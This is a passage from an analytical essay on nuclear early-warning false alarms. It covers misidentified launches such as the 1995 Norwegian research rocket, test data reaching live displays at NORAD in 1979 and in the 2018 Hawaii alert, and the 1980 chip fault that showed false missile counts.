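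A real missile should also produce a track whose launch area, path and impact area fit together. The moon produced a top-level alarm with no impact area, and the interference from vehicles appeared in only one fan. But a missile that has just entered the lower fan won't have a complete track either, so a missing impact area becomes better evidence of a false alarm as time passes. The false targets of 2002 show why a receiver shouldn't rely on the number of objects. Noise can create many false targets, but they are unlikely to follow plausible missile paths from one scan to the next.

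Solar noise could hide real missiles even when a receiver has correctly identified the sun as its source. The forecasters in 1967 could explain why the radars were disrupted, but they couldn't use those radars to show that no missiles were coming. To show that, a receiver needs dual phenomenology, meaning a second sensor that the same natural event has not disturbed.

The next warning system to enter service, in 1968, would have been a poor check on the BMEWS radars. It bounced high-frequency radio signals between the ground and the upper atmosphere, from transmitters on one side of the Soviet Union and China to receivers on the other, and detected the disturbance caused by a rising missile. In 1966 and 1967 it had detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches, according to Wainstein and colleagues. But a solar storm like that of May 1967 could have disrupted its signals while filling the BMEWS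 radars with noise. An infrared satellite would have been a better check, because a solar radio burst does not look like the heat of a rocket motor. If a working satellite had detected no launch, that would have been strong evidence that there was none.

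## Real objects given the wrong identity

A sensor that works correctly can still start a false alarm if the system or its users misidentify what it has detected. Space launches, missile tests and old rocket stages falling out of orbit can all resemble an attack. In air defence, similar errors have led crews to shoot down airliners and friendly aircraft. Dual phenomenology gives less protection here than it does against false alarms caused by the moon or the sun, because a satellite and a radar will both detect a real rocket. The receiver has to work out what the object is, where it is going and whether anyone meant to send it there.

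### How a system infers identity and destination

A heat signature shows roughly what kind of motor is burning, but not what the rocket is carrying. Research rockets sometimes use surplus military motors, so a signature that matches a known missile can come from a research rocket.

A radar adds the object's speed and direction. After the motor stops, a computer can estimate the launch and impact points from the object's position and velocity, because gravity determines most of the remaining flight. Speed also helps distinguish types of object. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres per second, while a missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres needs only about 5.

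A small difference in a missile's speed can move its landing point a long way. If we ignore the atmosphere and the Earth's rotation, the greatest distance a missile can travel after its motor stops is given by sin(*a*/2) = *Q*/(2 − *Q*), where *a* is the angle between launch and impact as seen from the Earth's centre, and *Q* is the square of the missile's speed divided by the square of 7.9 kilometres per second.

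| Speed when the motor stops | Greatest range |
|---|---|
| 4 km/s | 1,900 km |
| 5 km/s | 3,200 km |
| 6 km/s | 5,300 km |
| 7 km/s | 8,900 km |

Near the end of its burn, a missile accelerating at five times the force of gravity gains 1 kilometre per second about every 20 seconds. A system that has tracked only part of the burn can't predict when the motor will stop, so it can't determine which row of the table will apply. An error of 5 degrees in the estimated direction also moves the predicted impact point of a 3,000-kilometre flight about 250 kilometres to one side. These uncertainties make the threat fan wide at first, but it narrows as the track gets longer.

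A short track can also make a falling satellite look like a missile. The path of a satellite in a stable orbit never meets the ground. Once the atmosphere has slowed the satellite enough, its calculated path meets the ground at two points, one ahead of the satellite and one behind it. A computer that traces the path backwards could mistake the point behind for a launch site.

### The radar track off Oregon, 3 October 1979

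At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command center called Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A threat assessment conference was under way. In a memo to Brzezinski that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) wrote that one of three west coast radars had reported a submarine-launched missile. The predicted impact point was 150 nautical miles off the coast of Oregon.

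According to Odom, the duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call, NUCFLASH, which would have brought in Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officers considered it, but the duty officer decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The predicted impact point was in open ocean, where an attacker would have gained little by striking, but Odom did not mention this as a reason for doubt.

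Odom found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. That phrase is easy to misunderstand, because NORAD could be confident that its equipment was tracking something without knowing what the object was. A few weeks earlier, the warning radar in North Dakota had also reported a track with high confidence. The track was accurate, but the object was a piece of space debris falling out of orbit.

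A falling rocket body probably caused the October alarm, but this is unproven and less certain than the official reports suggest. Hart and Goldwater attributed the report from the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, to a falling rocket body. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling Soviet object look "less probable". He added that the software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile, and that the cause might remain unknown indefinitely. Analysts may have matched the track to a particular rocket body later, but neither Hart and Goldwater nor GAO explained how anyone reached that conclusion.

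### The Soviet missile test of March 1980

On 15 March 1980 (the evening of 14 March in Washington), Soviet forces launched submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, for troop training. The launches were not unusual, but *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the fan of one missile covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m., and the threat assessment conference began two minutes later. The plane that served as the president's airborne command post started to roll. Officers ended the conference after five minutes because they had determined the missiles would land in Kamchatka, a Soviet peninsula north-east of the Kurils. Odom thought they might have avoided the conference, but he had heard enough on the line to consider it prudent.

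The fan was probably wider than the missile's range justified. Hart and Goldwater identified the missiles as SS-N-6s, which most references give a range of 2,400 to 3,000 kilometres. An SS-N-6 could have reached the western Aleutian Islands, but not Canada or Oregon, which is more than 5,500 kilometres from the Kurils. If the system had confidently identified the type at once, it could have cut most of North America from the fan. It may instead have calculated the fan from the early track alone.

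The sources also disagree on the number of missiles. Odom wrote of two, while Hart and Goldwater counted four, as did GAO. They may have been counting different parts of the same exercise.

GAO's list of conferences places the Mount Hebo radar in the October 1979 case, but the next page attributes the 15 March alert to the same radar. October must be right, because Odom's memos and Hart and Goldwater both place Mount Hebo there, and the March missile, flying from the Kurils to Kamchatka, would have stayed below the horizon of a radar in Oregon.

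### The Norwegian research rocket, 25 January 1995

The best-known case of mistaken identity involved a rocket launch that scientists had announced weeks in advance. At dawn on 25 January 1995, a Norwegian-American team launched a four-stage Black Brant XII from Andøya, an island off north-western Norway, to study the northern lights. The fullest account is a Washington Post article by David Hoffman, which Roberts entered into the Congressional Record in the US Senate speech *NATO Expansion* (1998). The last stage burned out 93 seconds after launch, when the rocket was climbing almost straight up. It reached about 1,450 kilometres and came down as planned near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, about 24 minutes after launch. Norwegian officials said it never came within 185 miles of the Russian border (Los Angeles Times, *'Missile Attack' on Russia Was Just a Science Probe*, 1995).

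Norway had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, but this was the largest. Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded Russia's warning radars, said that civilian and nuclear missiles look practically the same early in flight. He said the rocket could have travelled 3,500 kilometres on the best trajectory, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is only about 1,850 kilometres from Andøya, but the rocket had enough energy to reach it. To coast to an altitude of 1,450 kilometres, a rocket needs a speed of nearly 5 kilometres per second, which would carry it about 3,000 kilometres if it flew at a lower angle.

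The steep climb should have counted against an attack on a Russian city. But it was also consistent with another feared scenario, in which an American submarine fired a single Trident missile to explode high above Russia and blind its radars before a larger attack. The presence of only one missile had been one of the most reassuring facts, but it was much less so if a first strike of this kind was possible.

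Norway's foreign ministry had sent neighbouring countries a notice, dated 21 December in Hoffman's article and 14 December in the Los Angeles Times. It gave a launch window of 15 January to 10 February, depending on the weather. Earlier notices had reached the radar crews, but this one got lost in the Russian bureaucracy.

Nikolai Devyanin, chief designer of the Russian president's nuclear briefcase, said the crews' superiors could reprimand them for a false alarm, but a real missile could reach the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula within five or six minutes. The crews also remembered Mathias Rust, a young German who had flown a small plane through Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed in Red Square. They accurately reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty decided it was better to pass the alert on than to take the blame for a disaster.

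According to Devyanin, the alert then went through the command network to three briefcases, held by President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The three men spoke by telephone and followed the flight on their terminals. The briefcases could transmit only permission to fire, while the General Staff controlled the launch. Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. An officer later told the newspaper Izvestia that the track pointed towards Spitsbergen, so his station did not need to take extraordinary action.

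A false account spread after the military had resolved the alarm. That afternoon, a Russian military source told the news agency Interfax that Russia had shot down a combat missile. About 50 minutes later, Interfax quoted another source who said the missile had landed outside Russia that morning. The first report had briefly moved the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark.

### How dangerous was it?

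Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, wrote that the launch led Russia to prepare a nuclear attack on the United States. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Other accounts describe something much less serious. *This Week in History* (Russia Matters, 2020), which collects Western and Russian accounts, quotes Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, who wrote that the alert reached Yeltsin's briefcase but reportedly not the launch teams at missile bases. Bruce Blair said the strategic forces did receive a signal to increase their readiness. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that there had been some sort of alert, but not a full strategic one.

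The alarm may not have reached Yeltsin that day. Yeltsin said he had used the briefcase for the first time and had tracked the rocket "from beginning to end". He can't have followed the whole flight live, because the alert had to pass through the radar crew and the duty general first. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Russia Matters in 2020 that the alarm was highly unlikely to have gone that far, and that officials might well have staged the briefcase scene the next day. Yeltsin had a motive for publicity, because the war in Chechnya was damaging Russia's image as a military power. However, about 15 years earlier, Podvig had written in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. He also noted that Russia had never officially disclosed the details.

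Podvig's stronger argument is that the Russian system would not launch in response to a single missile, and that its standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Russian military research institute, also saw no danger. Their view is persuasive for one rocket in a calm period, but outsiders can't check the procedure. Podvig acknowledged in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006) that Russia had never disclosed how much it relied on launch on warning.

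Geoffrey Forden, a physicist at MIT, argued in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Russia had another reason for calm because its satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock and must have shown that no mass attack was coming from there. But the radar crews feared a Trident launched from a submarine, which the satellites could not rule out. According to the article that Roberts reprinted, the satellites watching the missile fields could not see launches from the ocean, and Russia's two other warning satellites covered the oceans only in part.

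The evidence therefore points to a serious alert at the warning centre, and perhaps a call to the president, but no public evidence shows that anyone came close to ordering a launch. The case is still worrying because it happened in calm times, and officers would have been more willing to believe the same report in a crisis.

### The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan, 9 March 2022

In 2022, Pakistan's air defences correctly detected a missile from India but could not tell from its track whether the launch was intentional. Pakistan's military spokesman said the air force picked up a fast-moving object over India at 6:43 p.m. on 9 March and tracked it from near Sirsa, in the north. The object turned towards Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu at 6:50. It flew at about 40,000 feet and up to three times the speed of sound, and travelled 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It damaged property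 but killed nobody.

Press reports identified the missile as a BrahMos, a cruise missile that India developed with Russia. A cruise missile flies under power and can steer, so its destination is much harder to predict from an early track than a ballistic missile's. The missile was in Pakistani airspace for less than four minutes, and radar could not show whether it carried a warhead.

Pakistan's military said the air force had taken the tactical actions its procedures required, but Pakistan did not fire back. The military's spokesman announced the incident the next day, described the object as an unarmed supersonic missile, and asked India to explain. Bloomberg later reported, from unnamed sources, that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile to strike India but held back because something seemed wrong. Neither government confirmed this.

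India acknowledged the launch on 11 March. Its defence ministry said a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had led to an accidental firing, called the incident "deeply regrettable" and ordered an inquiry. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation and asked why India had not told it immediately. In August, the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers, saying they had departed from standard procedures. This explanation put more blame on people than the first statement had. Pakistan rejected the inquiry as inadequate.

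### Signs of mistaken identity and ways to prevent it

A single object from a known test site is a common sign of this error, especially if its track is still too short to give a definite impact point. Agreement between sensors doesn't make the error less likely. Podvig considers false or misinterpreted warnings the hardest kind of accident to recognise, because events inside the command system look essentially the same as they would in a real attack.

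The simplest remedy is a launch notice that reaches the person watching the radar. The 1995 notice covered almost four weeks, so even a crew that had received it would have needed another message giving the day and hour. In January 1999, according to the Jamestown Foundation, Norway notified Russia of another research rocket. Russian sensors detected it and confirmed that its path posed no threat, and a spokesman announced this matter-of-factly. A working system should produce this kind of calm response, though one case doesn't prove that the notice made the difference.

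Existing launch-notice agreements have gaps. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, but this agreement did not cover a Norwegian research rocket. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests, but not cruise missile tests. No agreement can provide advance notice of an accident. Sokov, in PONARS Eurasia's *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War*, proposed rules for certain civilian launches.

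An attacker could also send a false notice, so operators should treat a notice as a prediction and check that the launch site, time and direction match what they see. In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow to exchange warning data, but they had not carried out the agreement when Podvig wrote in 2006. Forden objected that Russia would never trust the United States to report its own attack, and that in 1995 the centre would only have made it easier to pass on the launch notice. His objection is sound for warning data during an attack, but the missing notice was the main problem in 1995, so a reliable way to deliver it would have been useful.

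Longer tracking resolved both the Kuril and the Norwegian cases within minutes. A missile from a nearby submarine may not leave enough time for this. Even from a complete track, Pakistan could not have determined whether India had fired on purpose.

A direct call can address that question. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a September 1976 protocol that updated the US-Soviet hotline arrangements. India and Pakistan also have a military hotline, but Pakistan says India did not promptly tell it about the missile. A caller can lie or may not yet know what has happened. The call is most useful if the country that launched the missile calls first, because the other side may have only minutes to decide whom to ask.

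## Test data shown as a live warning

A receiver may also need to know whether an attack on the screen is simulated data from a test or training session, and the display is a poor way to find out.

A simulated attack usually lacks the flaws that exposed other false alarms. The moon produced no impact points, and there was only one object off Oregon. Test writers give the missiles plausible launch sites, paths and targets to see how the software and crews would cope with a real attack. This realism improves the test but makes the scenario harder to recognise if it reaches the live system.

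Suppose that simulated data reach the live displays once in ten years and look exactly like a real attack. In the calm conditions of the earlier example, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack on any day, a mass attack on the screen would be about 27 times more likely to be a test than real. In the crisis example, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, it would be nearly four times more likely to be real. Knowing whether anyone is running a test therefore helps a great deal. If one test in 1,000 leaks onto the live displays, an attack that appears on a test day in calm conditions is about 100 times more likely to be simulated than real.

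The point where simulated data enter the chain also affects which feeds they reach. Data that enter at a central computer can reach every command post that relies on it, but not the direct feeds from the sensors. Data that enter at a radar or a satellite ground station may reach the direct feeds as well.

### The NORAD alarm of 9 November 1979

In the best-known case, simulated data entered NORAD's central computer. Forden says the alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., which does not fit the popular story that it woke Brzezinski at three in the morning. Screens at NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon and Fort Ritchie showed a massive Soviet strike on American nuclear forces and command posts. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. The system also sent such warnings automatically to command centres in Canada and Britain.

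The most useful official account is a top-secret memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski under the heading *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference.

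Officers at SAC and the Pentagon found anomalies within 60 seconds because they had direct feeds from some of the sensors. NORAD's own staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. The infrared satellites and their links were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way.

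Brown said the conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes and adds that the test data ran for three. The six- and eight-minute figures may cover different intervals, since the foundation counted from the first appearance of the data to NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way.

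By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had left Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the defense secretary. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which briefed NATO allies, said the fighters carried no nuclear weapons and turned back within a few minutes.

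Accounts conflict on whether the alarm reached the nuclear forces. Forden says launch crews for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. Wright says bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered any increase in the alert of nuclear forces. He had a motive to reassure the president, but his account was secret and written less than two weeks after the event, so it deserves more weight. It is consistent with a preliminary warning to missile crews. The reports about bombers may result from confusion with June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines.

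Brown concluded that the events provided "considerable reassurance" because people had overridden a computer's mistake. But the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

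Brown's conclusion is fair for the conditions of that morning, when the sensors were working, no unrelated missiles were in flight, and there was no immediate crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is the main study of such accidents, argued that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time or if tensions had been higher.

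### A training tape or a software test?

In many accounts, someone loaded the wrong tape. Forden and Wright describe a training tape, and Wright adds that a technician put it into the computer by mistake. In the version from UPI (2019), a lieutenant colonel with access to the wrong machine loaded a war games tape. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes a test disk instead of a tape.

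Official records point to a software test. GAO called the data a test scenario. The National Security Archive rejects the "wrong tape" story and says that software simulating a Soviet attack was testing NORAD's computers when the simulation "was inexplicably transferred" to the regular warning display. Smith's later Air Force article, *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, says the testers meant to use an off-line backup but ran the scenario on the live system. The article also says that the command centres notified the president, which the declassified record contradicts, so it isn't reliable on the details.

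NORAD never found out exactly what happened. A review board, similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents, spent four months on the case and ran its last test on 14 February 1980. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger (1980), reported that nobody could reproduce the precise failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

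The versions are fairly close, since the State Department described part of a recorded test scenario, which could well have been on a tape. The evidence supports a recording made for a test, but it does not show that anyone picked up the wrong one. This difference affects the remedy, because better tape labels would not stop data from crossing between two connected machines.

### A test tape and a satellite: Moorestown, 28 October 1962

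In his book, Sagan described a precedent for his worry about coincidences. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force hurriedly turned a few radars, including one at Moorestown, New Jersey, towards Cuba to watch for missile launches. Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, the Moorestown operators told NORAD by voice line that a missile from Cuba would hit 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02.

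The predicted time passed without an explosion. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported the test target as real. Either event alone would probably have been harmless, since the operators knew about the tape and satellites passed regularly. When the two coincided, they saw a real object on the radar and interpreted it as a launch because of the tape.

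The usual checks were not available. Other radars covering the same area were out of operation, so nobody could compare their data with Moorestown's. The crew normally received a schedule of satellite passes, but the centre that supplied it had been given other work because of the crisis.

The 1962 alarm was harder to dismiss than the one in 1979, although it involved only one missile. Moorestown was watching Cuba because the government thought a launch from there was possible, so a real launch was much more likely than usual. A missile from Cuba would also have reached Florida within minutes. Officers found the 1979 error by comparing sensors, but in 1962 only the absence of an explosion showed that the alarm was false, and waiting for that would have been too late to protect anyone from a real missile.

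### The wrong tape: the broadcast message of 20 February 1971

A wrong tape did cause an earlier error at Cheyenne Mountain, although that explanation is doubtful for the 1979 error. The National Warning Center there sent a weekly test of the Emergency Broadcast System, which let the president address the public in a crisis. At 9:33 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 20 February 1971, a teletype operator loaded the tape for a real emergency instead of the test tape. This sent radio and television stations an order to stop normal programming at once.

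The message was authentic but had been sent by mistake. It carried that day's code word, "hatefulness", which stations could check against a list in a sealed envelope. A code word can confirm that a message came from the right office, but not that the office meant to send it.

Many stations did not air the alert. Some staff did not notice it or did not know what to do, while others suspected a mistake because it had arrived at the usual time for the test. The timing was a good reason for suspicion, but an attack could also have begun at 9:33 on a Saturday. These stations should not all be counted as having caught the error, because the same behaviour would have left many listeners without a warning if the message had been real.

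The centre's first cancellations of the message lacked the correct code word, so stations that followed the rules could not accept them. The centre took 40 minutes to send one with the right word, "impish".

### The Hawaii missile alert of 13 January 2018

In Hawaii, the simulated event was a telephone call, and an employee responded by sending a live warning. Early news reports said the employee had picked the wrong item from a menu. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated and rejected this explanation, finding that the employee believed the threat was real (MPR News, 2018).

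At 8:05 a.m., during a shift change at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, the night supervisor began a missile drill without notice. He telephoned the day shift's warning officers, pretended to be from US Pacific Command and played a recording. The recording began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the script between them included "This is not a drill". One officer later said he had heard "This is not a drill" but not "exercise, exercise, exercise". The others understood that it was a drill.

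The officer chose the live alert and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. The same prompt appeared before test messages, so it gave him no new reason to stop. The agency sent the alert to phones, radio and television at 8:07, according to the FCC's *Preliminary Report* (2018). It warned that a ballistic missile was heading for Hawaii and that people should take shelter immediately, and it too included the statement that this was not a drill.

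It isn't certain that the officer made an honest mistake. Next TV's *FCC*, a report on the preliminary findings, said the commission could not tell whether he had mistaken the drill for an attack or had sent the alert knowing it was a drill. The FCC had his written statement but had not yet been able to interview him. His account is plausible because the recording did contain the phrase he said he heard.

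The agency's procedures were at fault whichever version is true. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018), a miscommunication between the two shift supervisors left the drill without enough supervision. The agency also did not require a second warning officer to confirm a missile alert before it went out. A second officer would probably have stopped this one, since the others in the room knew it was a drill. Hawaii's own investigators, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*, blamed weak management controls, poor software design and human factors.

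The agency knew about the error almost at once but was slow to tell the public. Officials told the governor at 8:09 that there was no missile. At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped the networks from repeating it but sent nothing to people who had already received it. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) found that the first authoritative correction appeared on social media at 8:20, 13 minutes after the alert. A correction through the alert system took 38 minutes, which is longer than an intercontinental missile's flight.

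The agency was late in correcting the alert because it had no plan for a false alarm and had not prepared a correction. Staff had to work out what kind of message they could use and then write it. Nicole McGinnis (2018), an FCC official, said in her Senate testimony, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, that the delay had made the panic worse.

### Keeping test data apart from live data

The most reliable safeguard is to run tests on equipment that is not connected to the live chain. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979, but the request was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, Brown told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without coordination and warning had made a repeat impossible. The ban relied on people and switches, and within four months the system had treated test data as real two more times.

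The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes an error on 5 March 1980, when engineers were running simulations at the new Pave Paws radar on the west coast, which was not yet operational. Two tests went well, but during the next one the radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one and sent it to NORAD. NORAD called a missile display conference a minute later and recognised the error.

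The next day's test involved an infrared satellite and its ground station in Australia. Someone there put a switch in the wrong position, and the station transmitted test data as real. In the two memos on file, the Joint Staff blamed the operator in Australia, while William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote that the operator's colleague at Buckley in Colorado had given the wrong order.

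This second error could have been harder to catch than the one in November because the false data came from the sensor's own ground station, so an officer who checked the direct satellite feed might have found the same false launches there. But the organisers had told everyone about the test 72 hours ahead, switched on test lights in NORAD's command post and kept a voice line open to all users. Everyone concerned recognised the problem immediately, and no forces reacted.

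NORAD then got its separate facility, in Colorado Springs, for $16 million. GAO described it as a place where engineers could develop software and test it under heavy loads on a working equivalent of the system in the mountain. GAO expected this to prevent another alarm like that of November 1979, which was reasonable for alarms caused by software tests. The facility would not have prevented either of the March errors, which began at a radar and a satellite ground station. Operators also need to test the real sensors and links together from time to time, which they can't do on a copy of the system.

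For those tests, each simulated missile in the data should carry a mark identifying it as simulated, and every program in the chain must copy that mark, all the way to the display. A label at the top of the message is not enough, because a centre that turns a direct feed into a processed feed may extract the missile count without the label. Engineers can check this by sending marked data through the whole chain and looking for any screen where the mark is missing.

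Even a good mark on test data creates a risk of missed detections. Treating unmarked data as live is safer, because losing the mark then causes a false alarm, whereas treating unmarked data as a test could let a fault hide a real attack. A display should also show marked data distinctively instead of deleting them. The test lights and open voice line of March 1980 added some protection because they were separate from the data, so a wrong switch position could not remove them.

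Spoken drills need the same care. Listeners to the Hawaii recording heard both that the event was a drill and that it was real, and anyone who missed a few seconds could have heard only that it was real. A drill script should never say that the event is real, even if leaving this out makes the drill less realistic.

Some errors will still get through, so a public alert service should write its cancellation message in advance, authorize the person on duty to issue it, and send it through the same channels as the alert. Hawaii stopped repeating its alert after five minutes, but this did not tell people that they could leave shelter.

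A cancellation needs at least as much authentication as the alert, because an enemy could use a false cancellation to persuade people to ignore a real attack. The stations that waited for the right code word in 1971 were following a sensible rule, and the warning centre should have had that word ready to send.

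## Corrupted messages and lost links

NORAD's equipment corrupted its warning messages three times between 28 May and 6 June 1980, although the sensors had correctly detected no attack. A link can also go dead, and the receiver must then decide whether the silence means a breakdown or an attack, as SAC had to in November 1961.

The accounts of the 1980 alarms don't fully agree. Defense Secretary Brown's memo to President Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), gives missile counts and intervals. A NORAD officer's talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), lists clock times. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* compares both with the Senate report.

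### The alarms of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2020 intercontinental missiles, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars. At nearly the same time, the display at Fort Ritchie showed 9000. SAC's figure vanished after six seconds and Fort Ritchie's about as quickly, so nobody alerted any forces. But NORAD began a technical investigation.

The alarm of 3 June lasted about half an hour. The table gives times in Eastern Daylight Time. It follows Podvig's alignment of the clock times and counts Brown's intervals from a start at 2:25 a.m.

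| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2:21 | The Pentagon's display briefly shows missiles that pose no threat | Budura |
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | Brown |
| 2:27 | SAC sends its bomber and tanker crews to start their engines | Budura |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything | Budura |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2020 intercontinental missiles | Brown |
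| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles | Brown |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference | Budura |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false | Budura |
| 2:49 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference | Budura |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off | Budura |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack | Budura |
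| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later | Brown |

Shortly after the first conference began, a display, probably the Pentagon's, also showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed.

Hart and Goldwater put the start at about 2:26. They wrote that SAC telephoned NORAD soon after the first display and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch, but Podvig found no other account of this call. In their version, SAC's display then cleared and the crews shut down their engines before the second set of false missiles appeared. Brown did not mention the clearing or the shutdown.

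It's also unclear when NORAD gave its assessment. Brown wrote that the Pentagon requested one after the threat assessment conference began, but according to Budura's timeline, NORAD had already reported twice before then that there was no attack. Hart and Goldwater explained the conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this explanation too generous, because the officers could have ended the incident much earlier. His criticism is persuasive if NORAD had called the information false nine minutes before.

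The error returned on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2000 intercontinental missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 and Fort Ritchie's showed 2020. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. By Budura's times, NORAD formally reported three and a half minutes after the first display that there was no attack, and the conference ended 30 seconds later. False counts kept appearing for another ten minutes, and Brown wrote that SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false count.

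NORAD may have caused this alarm by trying to find the fault. It had put its computers back into their 3 June configuration, and Hart and Goldwater say it was hoping to reproduce the error. It had also installed a software trap to catch bad messages, but it did not stop these messages. Engineers were experimenting on equipment still connected to the command posts, as with the test data of November 1979.

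The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on 6 June, resolves two smaller disputes. In it, Odom told Brzezinski that the afternoon's alarm had stayed below the level of a threat assessment conference. This supports Podvig's account over GAO's, which listed such a conference for 6 June. Odom also wrote that the president's airborne command post "did not move". Podvig applied this remark to 3 June, but a Pentagon fact sheet that Carter read two days after that date said the plane had taxied into position for take-off. The two documents don't conflict, because Odom was describing 6 June.

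### How zeros became 2s

The fault was in a multiplexer, a small computer that prepared NORAD's messages for the other command posts. It replaced some of the zeros in the filler messages with 2s. Both the digits it changed and the command posts that received them varied at random.

NORAD's own display received its information by another route, so it never showed the false missiles. If SAC did telephone on 3 June, NORAD's staff could truthfully say they saw no attack, but they could not see the message that had alarmed SAC.

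Most of the reported counts follow from this fault. In a field of four zeros, changing one zero to a 2 can produce 0002, 0200 or 2000, and changing two can produce 0220 or 2020. The National Security Archive gives an example in which three zeros become 002 or 200, but a three-digit field could not have shown 2020.

The digits 0 and 2 are also easy to confuse electronically, because their codes differ by only one bit. They are 0000 and 0010 in binary-coded decimal, which stores each digit as four bits, and 0110000 and 0110010 in ASCII. Engineers traced the fault to a 74175 chip, a standard part that stores four bits. One bad output on such a chip could turn a 0 into a 2 without changing anything else. This is an inference from the codes and the type of chip, since neither Brown nor Hart and Goldwater described the failure at the level of bits.

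Podvig points out that the fault does not explain the 6 on 6 June or the 9000 on 28 May. In binary-coded decimal, 6 is 0110, so a second bit would have had to change. Alternatively, a display that added up several counts could have shown 6 if three of them had each become 2. The 9 is harder to explain because the bit that distinguishes 2 from 0 is not set in its code, 1001. Adding up four-digit counts made of 0s and 2s could produce 9000, but only with at least five counts and an unlikely combination of errors. Someone may also have misread or mistyped the number. Budura did not include 9000 when he listed typical false counts.

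Investigators were fairly sure that the chip had caused the June alarms but could not prove it. Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip was responsible, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins. However, Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. This can happen with an intermittent fault, but also with a working chip that was wrongly blamed. *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) quotes a Pentagon document as saying that the 46-cent chip "simply wore out", a firmer conclusion than the tests justified.

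### Why officers doubted the displays but still alerted forces

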